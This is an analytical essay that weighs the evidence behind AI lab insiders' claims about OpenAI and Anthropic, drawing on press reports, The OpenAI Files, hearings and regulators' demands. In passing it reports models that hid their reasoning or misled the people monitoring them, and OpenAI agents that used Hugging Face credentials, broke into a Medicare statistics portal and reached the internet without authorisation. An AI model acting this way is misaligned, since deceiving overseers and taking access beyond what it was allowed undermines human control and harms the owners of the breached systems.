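In June 2024, Aschenbrenner alluded to a security breach at OpenAI while describing his dismissal on a podcast. A month later, The New York Times reported the details in an article that The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Early in 2023, a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from an employee discussion forum, but he did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff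 at an all-hands meeting that April but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either, because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The Times had only two sources, both unnamed, but the breach was easy to corroborate because the executives had announced it to a room full of employees. It would have been hard for OpenAI to deny, and the replies that the Times printed did not dispute it. The two sources may have known only what the executives told them, though. In that case, if the executives had understated what the hacker took, the sources would have done the same.

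Aschenbrenner went further in a memo he sent the board after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The breach gives him some support, since a government's hackers could presumably do at least as well as a private individual. But the hacker stole messages, not model weights, and a break-in early in 2023 doesn't show how well OpenAI protected its weights a year later. An independent security audit would be much better evidence. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of his claims about its work but didn't say which. Matt Knight, its head of security, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

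The report also doesn't establish why he was dismissed. OpenAI fired him about a year after it told staff about the breach, and it denies that his concerns played any part in the decision. The breach is no evidence about why he lost his job, though readers who learn that he was right about the hacker may be more inclined to believe the rest of his story.

A day after the Times published, Fortune (2024) wrote that the hacker "was not thought to be associated with a foreign government", but did not mention that the Times had attributed this belief to OpenAI's executives. The attribution matters because the executives had used the belief to justify not calling the FBI, which could have investigated whether it was true.

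### What insiders told Axios in November 2026

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen sources, far more than Kahn, the Post or the Times had. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not name the employees.

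Two dozen is the total for the whole Axios article. Axios did not say that two dozen people had seen each thing it described, or that all of them opposed a release. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Two dozen people can show that serious worry exists at both companies, but not how common it is among several thousand employees.

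The sources described internal models that hid how they had reached an answer or gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also described tests in which a model was difficult or impossible to control. Some of this could be checked against transcripts and logs, but the labs hold those records. Deciding whether an explanation was misleading would also take some interpretation. For now, other insiders have corroborated the claims, but outsiders have no evidence of which model did what, or how often.

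Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* also reports the sources' fear that their executives are "out of touch" with the danger and will choose profit over safety. This is a judgement about motive and a prediction, so more sources would not make it easier to prove.

Neither company issued a denial in its published reply. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic could prove the delay by publishing its dates. That autumn, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal tests. This also supports the employees on a narrow point, that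 the company itself had judged at least one model unfit for release.

The story also drew weaker testimony from Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs had begun to shift in June. He may well know some of the people who spoke to Axios, so his remark could be based on the same sources.

### Who made The OpenAI Files, and from what

On June 18, 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, a website that collects complaints about OpenAI. One, the Midas Project, monitors AI companies and campaigns against what it sees as corner-cutting. The other, the Tech Oversight Project, wants lawmakers to be as wary of OpenAI as they are of the older technology giants.

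The OpenAI Files site has more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. It covers OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm, Altman's integrity, conflicts of interest, and transparency and safety. Claims by departing employees are only part of it, and much of the rest is about investors and corporate control. The Tech Oversight Project's press release for the launch, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), reports more than 200 sources, including testimonies from dozens of former employees.

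Almost all of the material in The OpenAI Files was already public. Field reports in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, spent about a year collecting it and a month turning it into a report. The sources were corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press articles, many of which Field's publication, The Verge, had covered as separate stories. Nolan (2025) also noted in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that news outlets had already reported much of it. Neither journalist mentioned a leaked document or a new witness.

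The new part of The OpenAI Files was its analysis, which includes charts of OpenAI's corporate structure and a list of Altman's investments in companies that do or might do business with OpenAI. Field describes the chart of the current structure and the list of investments as the makers' "best guess". A regulator could use these guesses to decide which records to request, but the guesses remain unconfirmed until someone checks them against the records.

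Johnston told Field that The OpenAI Files was "an archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, but its makers had already drawn some. They wanted OpenAI to keep its limits on investors' profits, put its founding mission first and accept stronger oversight. In the launch-day press release, Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". Several insiders had accused him of that, but nobody had established it as fact. Some have since repeated the accusation under oath, and Altman denies it.

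### Two entries traced back to their origin

The home page of *The OpenAI Files* displays six criticisms of OpenAI's treatment of staff, its handling of safety, or Altman himself, each with its own date and source.

| Item on the home page | Where it first appeared | Whose account it is |
|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements forbade criticism for life | Vox, May 2024 | The agreement, which the reporter had seen |
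| Altman was psychologically abusive | The Washington Post, December 2023 | Unnamed senior employees |
| Murati was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" | The Atlantic, May 2025 | Mira Murati |
| Altman should not have "the finger on the button" | The Atlantic, May 2025 | Ilya Sutskever |
| Safety had taken a back seat to products | X, May 2024 | Jan Leike |
| OpenAI had a culture of recklessness and secrecy | The New York Times, June 2024 | Nine current and former employees |

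A person skimming the home page could easily count six separate accounts, but the remarks by Murati and Sutskever, which appear as separate entries, both come from one Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao. Nolan adds that, according to Hao, Murati made hers to staff in 2023, so Johnston and his colleagues were quoting Hao's report of something Murati had said about two years earlier. In her testimony for the Musk case, Murati said that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. Both statements may be accurate, since she could have changed her mind or distrusted a boss she didn't want to lose, but the home page shows only the more damaging one.

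The same two people may also be behind the Washington Post item. The Post reported that complaints by senior employees were a major factor in the board's decision to fire Altman. Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of memos that autumn from Slack messages and personnel documents, and Murati has said that she told the board what she was seeing, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Both fit the Post's description. If they were the employees it meant, three of the six items come from two people who worked closely together and may have shared information. The evidence comes from at most two named witnesses and an unknown number of others.

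The memos are better evidence than any of these quotations. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation drew on them and on more than 100 interviews, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". "Alleged" is appropriate because Sutskever chose which messages to include. A complete message from Altman, compared with a record of what he told someone else, could confirm a particular deception, which colleagues' opinions alone could not.

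The charge of recklessness comes from a New York Times article that accompanied the "Right to Warn" letter, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). The nine OpenAI insiders in the article had joined together "in recent days around shared concerns", and Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. Five of them were former employees who gave their names, which counts in their favour. But the group had agreed on a common message before the Times published it, so on the general charge of recklessness they are closer to one source than to nine.

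The Times article summarised the group's complaint as "a culture of recklessness and secrecy". The OpenAI Files uses almost the same words as a heading and cites the article beneath it as evidence, so the heading and the evidence have the same origin. The secrecy claim is still supported, because the exit agreement appears under the same heading and OpenAI admitted what it contained. For recklessness, the home page cites the group and, further down, Leike, who did not sign the letter and had criticised OpenAI before it appeared. That makes two sources, or slightly more if the five named people had each seen different things. The entry quotes only the article's opening sentence and omits Kokotajlo's specific allegation about the GPT-4 test in India, which Microsoft later admitted and which would have been better evidence.

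### The case for and against compilations

It was easy to discover that two of these entries had the same origin, because the collection gives dates and links to its sources. That is the best argument for collections like this. Statements by departing employees are scattered across podcasts, court files and posts on X, and a journalist writing about the latest resignation rarely has time to look for the earlier ones. Anyone who wants to test a claim can start from the list.

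The dates also let readers compare a company's promises with its later conduct. The home page places OpenAI's 2019 statement that its mission came before investor returns next to its December 2024 plan for a public benefit corporation, which must balance the two. Both texts are OpenAI's own, so readers can see that the language changed without relying on a former employee's word. Comparing records in this way can confirm claims about public commitments.

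A collection can also show a pattern that no single complaint would. Nolan reports that, according to Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Dario and Daniela Amodei had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the board fired Altman, so they could hardly have taken their complaint from the 2023 memos. When people from different periods describe similar behaviour, they are less likely to be repeating one another. The Amodeis went on to run Anthropic, and their rivalry with Altman is a reason for caution, although it doesn't explain why they left.

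The main objection is selection bias. The OpenAI Files looked for "documented concerns", and such a search would turn up something at any company with thousands of employees and heavy press coverage. Nobody knows how many people left OpenAI satisfied, because satisfied people rarely say so publicly. Forty complaints might be a lot or a few, depending on how many people were in a position to see the same things.

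The selection of material in The OpenAI Files also oversimplifies people. Murati appears on the home page as a critic of Altman, but in Kahn's article she is one of the executives whom sources described as turning down the Superalignment team's requests. A reader who knew her only from the Files would take her for a safety advocate. The home page also quotes the accusations without the company's replies, and it dates both Leike's and Sutskever's departures to "early 2024", though they left in mid-May. The error is trivial, but it is a good reason to check the linked sources before repeating the site's claims.

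The makers' advocacy is a weaker objection, because campaigners can quote accurately and readers can check the quotations. The makers say they received no money or help from Musk, Anthropic, Google or any other competitor of OpenAI. This is only their word, but it is specific enough to disprove. Their politics matter more when they summarise, as Haworth did in the press release, than when they reproduce a dated document.

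### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan, so it has not publicly said which entries, if any, it considers wrong. Two months later, it subpoenaed The Midas Project. A subpoena can compel someone who is not a party to a lawsuit to produce documents. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that a man brought it to the home of Johnston, the organisation's only employee, on the evening of August 19, 2025.

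The demand came from the Musk case. In April, OpenAI (2025) had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of making it "his project to take down OpenAI", and the company wanted to know whether he or another competitor was behind its critics. By October, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI had received subpoenas. They told NBC News that the demands were overly broad and looked like intimidation (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

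According to The Decoder, Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and uncover conflicts of interest. He also said that one recipient, the advocacy group Encode, had sided with Musk early in the case. He has a point, because readers would want to know if a rival had secretly paid for *The OpenAI Files*, and bank records are better evidence than the makers' statement of independence. Johnston wrote on X that Musk had nothing to do with it.

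But answering a question about funding requires only financial records and any correspondence with Musk's side. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Johnston says OpenAI also asked for "every former employee we had spoken to and what we said to them". It wanted his communications with journalists and lawmakers too. Those records might reveal coordination with Musk, but they would also identify former employees who had talked to a watchdog in confidence, some of whom may have feared for their equity as Kahn's sources did. Even if OpenAI never used a name, people who heard about the demand would have a new reason not to talk to the next person collecting such accounts.

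## What does testimony to legislators establish?

OpenAI could demand documents from a one-man nonprofit because it was a party to a lawsuit. Most members of Congress have no comparable power to get documents from OpenAI. They can write to the company or invite its chief executive to a hearing, but he can decline. Legislators in Washington, New York and Sydney have questioned current or former lab staff, and they learned most when they already had a fact to ask about.

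### What a lab can ignore

| Instrument | What the law requires of the lab | If the lab doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Letter with questions | Nothing | Bad publicity, and perhaps a subpoena later |
| Invitation to testify | Nothing | The hearing goes ahead without it |
| Sworn testimony | Truthful answers | A deliberate lie is perjury, but an evasive answer rarely brings a penalty |
| Subpoena | Attendance, documents or both | A court order or a contempt charge |

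Even a senior senator may not get the records he requests from a company. In July 2024, Grassley's staff twice asked OpenAI for records about its employment agreements, and on August 1 he wrote to Altman. His spokeswoman said the company had not yet provided them, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Vox had published the key pages of OpenAI's exit papers in May, so a reporter with help from former employees had obtained documents that the senator had not. OpenAI replied that its policy protected reports to government, but Grassley wanted the agreements so that he could check such assurances.

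An oath adds less than one might expect, because knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even for an unsworn witness. Sworn or not, a witness can say "I don't know" or answer a slightly different question, and without a document nobody can show that he knew more than he said.

If a company defies a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Either chamber can also ask a court to order compliance, which may take years if the company appeals. A subpoena can help a willing witness, because many NDAs allow disclosures required by law.

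### Saunders and Toner in the Senate, September 2024

On September 17, 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four people who had worked in or around the big AI companies, including Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer, and Toner, the former OpenAI board member.

Saunders made one claim that an auditor could have checked. He said weaknesses in OpenAI's security would, for long periods, have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that AGI might be as little as three years away. Toner told the senators that leading labs treated human-level AI as a serious goal, and that her time on the board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake.

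*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the witnesses' written statements beside their names. These were their own accounts, not company records. To test the security claim, the senators would have needed OpenAI's record of the weaknesses, the dates it fixed them, and a list of who had access in the meantime. Neither side has said publicly that the subcommittee asked for any of this. Nobody from OpenAI was on the witness list to confirm or deny the claim.

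The hearing wasn't really designed to settle whether the former insiders' claims were true. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened by saying that he and Hawley had a draft framework for regulating AI and wanted advice on strengthening it. He also said, before any witness had spoken, that companies were "cutting corners" on safety. He recalled Altman assuring him in his office that there would be safeguards and "red teams", so the senators had Altman's private assurance to set against the former insiders' statements.

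Aschenbrenner had also complained about OpenAI's security, so more than one insider has made the general charge. The specific claim about stealing GPT-4 remains untested. But if Saunders is right, hundreds of engineers had the same access, and any who knew about the weaknesses could corroborate it.

### New York, October 5, 2026

The New York City Council brought former insiders and lab representatives to the same hearing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, was promoting a package of AI bills, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Coxon testified voluntarily. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified under subpoena, which the council rarely issues.

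OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after Menin's office warned that it might subpoena them. SpaceX, which now houses Musk's AI business, was subpoenaed and replied by letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, as CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports. Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

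Most of the coverage went to Coxon's forecast that humanity would probably lose control of AI. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at the labs "and people do not check it that carefully anymore", which records could test. Anthropic had already confirmed the first part for its own code, reporting in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 percent of what it merged. Anthropic could test the second part by measuring how many of those changes a person reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many errors got through. Until someone produces figures like these, the claim about checking is one engineer's impression of his workplace.

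Kokotajlo said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. He left OpenAI about two years before the attack, so he didn't witness any of this. OpenAI's published timeline supports his claim about the delay. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents found and used Hugging Face credentials between July 10 and 12, and that OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19. A council member could have learned these dates from OpenAI's report without Kokotajlo's testimony.

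Turner had first-hand knowledge and described specific documents. He said he had tried to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon that contained "no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who Turner said "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed. Emails would show when the proposal arrived and how the executives handled it, and the contract would show its restrictions. Google has the emails and the contract, and Turner presumably kept his proposal. His account is untested, but it would be one of the easiest claims by a former employee to check.

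The four companies' representatives testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Menin asked each representative to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said, "I don't know," and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", as KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports, and concluded that none of the four companies could quantify the risk. She was also frustrated by their indirect answers about who is legally liable when a model causes serious harm.

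Dwyer's "I don't know" seems fair to me, since the council would have learned nothing about OpenAI's conduct from a confident number. She then said, more usefully, that OpenAI should not train a model unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. The council could have asked for the written case for whatever model OpenAI was training that week, its date, and the names of those who approved it. Wang, whom OpenAI had fired four days earlier, had co-led its work on such cases.

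### Sydney, October 6, 2026

Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney the next day and began with an apology. An OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the agent reached the non-public data on June 18, and that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10 by emailing a publicly listed address.

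Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. He conceded that the response had fallen short and that the company should have warned those affected much sooner.

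The committee got real admissions, partly because the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced the breach less than two weeks earlier and Kwon had no reason to dispute it. The government also has evidence that OpenAI can't alter, since the email is in the government's inbox and its server logs may show the intrusion. Only the date in August when OpenAI learned of the breach depends entirely on the company's word.

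The committee didn't discover the breach, however. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. If OpenAI had kept quiet and an employee had resigned over the breach, her claim could have met the same sort of general reply as Leike's. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites, and the committee had no established incident with which to challenge him.

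Kwon also gave a figure relevant to Leike's complaint about compute, saying that the share of OpenAI's total computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". He didn't say what the share was before. The figure doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge, because the company has far more compute now and a tenth of today's total could exceed the full amount it promised. Kwon may also have counted the roughly 7,000 processors OpenAI was then using to search old records for other incidents.

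Altman had declined to appear. An Australian committee can do little to compel an executive who stays in California, and Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company.

### Hawley's 16 questions

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on September 9, 2026. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and produce internal documents. Former and current insiders had some influence on the timing. Kapko (2026) notes in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley cited Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk.

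Hawley's questions were about the attack, so even complete answers would not have tested what Coxon and Hubinger had said. He asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw signs of trouble. He also asked about every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments, public servers or other outside systems, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). A full answer to the second question would do much to test Robinson's later claim that such incidents are typical, though only for OpenAI.

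Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. The company's own timeline partly supports him. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. Cybersecurity tests resumed in July, after the company had rebuilt the affected service. OpenAI says that staff did not understand the implications in May. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's outside assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour. The team's messages from May would help to show whether anyone recognised the danger and who heard about it.

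OpenAI responded publicly that it had carried out "an extensive investigation and published a detailed report", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Hawley had already complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from that report, as Axios noted. News coverage since October 1 mentions no published answers to his questions. OpenAI may have replied privately, and a committee may keep such replies confidential while it investigates.

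Hawley held a hearing on September 30, the day before his deadline. He said Altman had declined an invitation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, testified and urged labs and the government to tell the public more about incidents and safeguards. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the session ended without agreement on what to do next.

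### The House Democrats' letter

House Democrats had less power than Hawley because they were in the minority and could not call hearings. In August 2026, 19 of them had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with Altman and Dario Amodei. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that Johnson's spokesman did not respond to requests for comment.

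On the same day, 29 lawmakers led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI to ask how it monitored its agents during tests, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. House members also asked for internal incident logs by August 24, and OpenAI provided some of them a week late. Casar complained that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". Lawmakers can therefore obtain some records by letter, but the company decides which ones.

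Casar's next letter to OpenAI, on October 29, concerned the three researchers the company had fired. He and 19 colleagues sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due on November 13. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*.

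Casar had made up his mind before the researchers published their account. When news of the firings broke, he said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," as Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports. His questions are still good, and OpenAI could answer most of them from its personnel records.

The October letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly told them that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar did not mention these warnings. Casar had asked about monitoring, so the warnings were clearly relevant. The lawmakers knew about the omission only because the press had reported the warnings.

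News coverage after November 13 mentions no reply.

### Subpoena power from January 3, 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will control the committees when the new Congress meets on January 3. Most House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own authority. Senate chairs usually need the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote. Members such as Casar will still need a chair to act for them unless they become chairs themselves.

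A committee subpoena could reveal more than a lawsuit would. Neither an NDA nor a trade secret gives a company an automatic right to refuse Congress, and no judge's protective order would govern the documents, so the committee could decide what to publish. The demand must serve a legislative purpose, but that should be easy to show. For example, a committee considering Grassley's whistleblower bill would have reason to ask why OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

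Enforcement is less certain. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute a company for contempt, and President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax", will still be in office. Congress could go to court instead, but a lab with good lawyers could delay the case. Companies and committees often negotiate over which documents the company will hand over.

Senator Ed Markey has said that lawmakers will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", but claims by former AI lab employees have not been at the top of the list so far. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' stated plans. Its entries from November 23 to December 1 are mostly about the chipmaker Nvidia, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and how its chips reached China. Others are about Google's dealings with schools or about the technology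 companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security.

Jensen Huang's appearance before the Senate Banking Committee in early December shows why lawmakers need documents as well as witnesses. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he stood by his claim that Nvidia had vetted a Singapore company accused of routing its chips to China. "I made statements that were truthful," he replied, according to Mother Jones' *Congress finally had Jensen Huang in the hot seat* (2026). If Warren had had Nvidia's vetting file, she would not have needed to rely on his answer.

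To check the claims about OpenAI, a committee could start with any messages in which the two employees warned executives about monitoring, and any replies from the executives. These would be dated before the attack, and nobody would have written them for a hearing.

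## What do regulators learn, and how much becomes public?

An agency with investigative powers can demand messages like those without a committee vote. But the law usually obliges it to keep a company's records secret unless it brings a case. Officials may therefore learn from the records that a former employee was right and say nothing, so the public would still have to treat her claim as untested.

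In January 2024, under an executive order from President Biden, some AI developers had to start giving the Commerce Department their safety test results before releasing a model. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) reports that the department would not name the companies. If the rule covered GPT-4o, officials could have had its test results in May 2024, two months before the public learned that OpenAI had compressed the main evaluations into a week. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

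### Who may see what an agency collects

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States. It gathers evidence with civil investigative demands, which, like subpoenas, compel recipients to provide documents, written answers or testimony. If the FTC demands the logs of a test that a former employee says her lab skipped, its staff can read them but can't make them public without the lab's consent, and a journalist can't get them through a freedom-of-information request. The FTC may share them with a congressional committee that asks, or with another law enforcement agency that promises to keep them confidential.

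Other authorities have similar rules:

| Authority | What it normally keeps secret | What would make some of it public |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Whatever a company hands over under compulsion | A lawsuit, a settlement, or the company's formal challenge to a demand |
| SEC | The investigation and the whistleblower's identity | A lawsuit or a settled order |
| The EU's AI Office | Trade secrets, and anything whose release would harm an investigation | A formal decision such as a fine, probably with the secrets removed |
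| California | Labs' incident reports, their summaries of internal risk, and employees' reports | A lawsuit by the attorney general; yearly totals without names |

A company that wants to resist an FTC demand has to file a petition, which normally goes on the public record. A lab that cooperates can therefore keep the matter private.

If the FTC and a company settle, the agency publishes its complaint and a proposed consent order, in which the company accepts binding changes to its conduct. The public then has 30 days to comment. The complaint may describe the evidence in only a few pages, and the company usually neither admits nor denies the allegations. I would still treat a specific allegation as close to confirmation, because the FTC's staff have read the company's records and the company chose not to fight. It is not quite proof, since companies also settle to save money.

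If the FTC finds nothing wrong, it sometimes publishes a letter closing the case, but often it doesn't. Years of silence could mean that the lab was innocent, the evidence was thin, or the agency had turned to other work.

### The FTC's demands in 2023 and 2026

The FTC had sent OpenAI such a demand before. The Washington Post published all 20 pages of it in July 2023, and Altman complained that the investigation had started with a leak. *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, calls the demand's focus on advertising and marketing striking. The FTC asked for OpenAI's public statements about the accuracy and risks of its products, any research into what consumers understood about them, and information about a bug that had exposed some users' payment details.

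Outsiders know what the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023, but more than three years later they know almost nothing about what the agency learned. OpenAI's answers have not become public, and news coverage of the latest demands mentions no outcome from the 2023 inquiry.

The public learned more from a different kind of FTC inquiry. In January 2024, the FTC sent compulsory orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet for a study of their partnerships, and a year later its staff published a report. Congress gave the agency the power to conduct such studies partly so that it could publish the results, with trade secrets removed. That study was about investment and competition, but the FTC could use the same power to find out how long labs spend testing their models, and publish the answer without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

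The FTC has disclosed little about its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that a spokesperson confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, but would not give details. On October 14, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed sending the demands, but the public knows their contents only from a source who spoke to Axios. That source said the FTC is seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds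 that, according to the same source, the FTC plans to question top executives at both companies and later send demands to other AI companies.

The mixture of incident records and marketing suggests that the FTC wants to know whether the labs promised more safety than they delivered, which would make some former employees' claims relevant. OpenAI answered Robinson's essay by saying that it holds back models when it needs to slow down, and the FTC could compare that statement with the company's launch records. It would have less reason to ask whether the Superalignment team got enough compute, since that team's budget influenced few consumers' decisions to use ChatGPT. The planned demands to other companies may be the most useful for verification, because those companies' records would not depend on OpenAI's or Anthropic's own accounts.

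### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the chair of the SEC about the exit agreements that OpenAI used until that year. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award from the SEC. They asked the SEC to inspect every such agreement and to fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights.

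Less than a year earlier, in September 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy company, had paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements included one of these terms, requiring departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. The SEC's order became public because Monolith settled. In OpenAI's case, the SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint. It does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI since, and it seldom announces a decision not to bring one.

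The allegation that OpenAI required employees to ask its permission before talking to the authorities rests mainly on the whistleblowers' letter, so it is still untested in public. The SEC could have settled the question quickly by reading the agreements, and may have done so.

### What the states have asked for

State attorneys general also enforce consumer protection law, and they have been more open about what they are asking for. On August 4, 2026, a group of Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) relies on "facts already in the public record". The attorneys general quote a press report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. They also quote four anonymous people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

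Insiders had talked to reporters, whose stories prompted the attorneys general to act. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including records of employees' concerns, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the attorneys general also called on the company to protect its staff from retaliation.

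Alabama went further. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation on August 21, saying in his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) that he wanted to "uncover the facts". His office also published its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which contains 16 requests, most of them about the attack and similar incidents. Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify everyone there who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and request 9 requires all the related documents. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the request for names has no date limit. OpenAI must also list any documents it withholds as legally privileged, and say who destroyed any that no longer exist, when and why.

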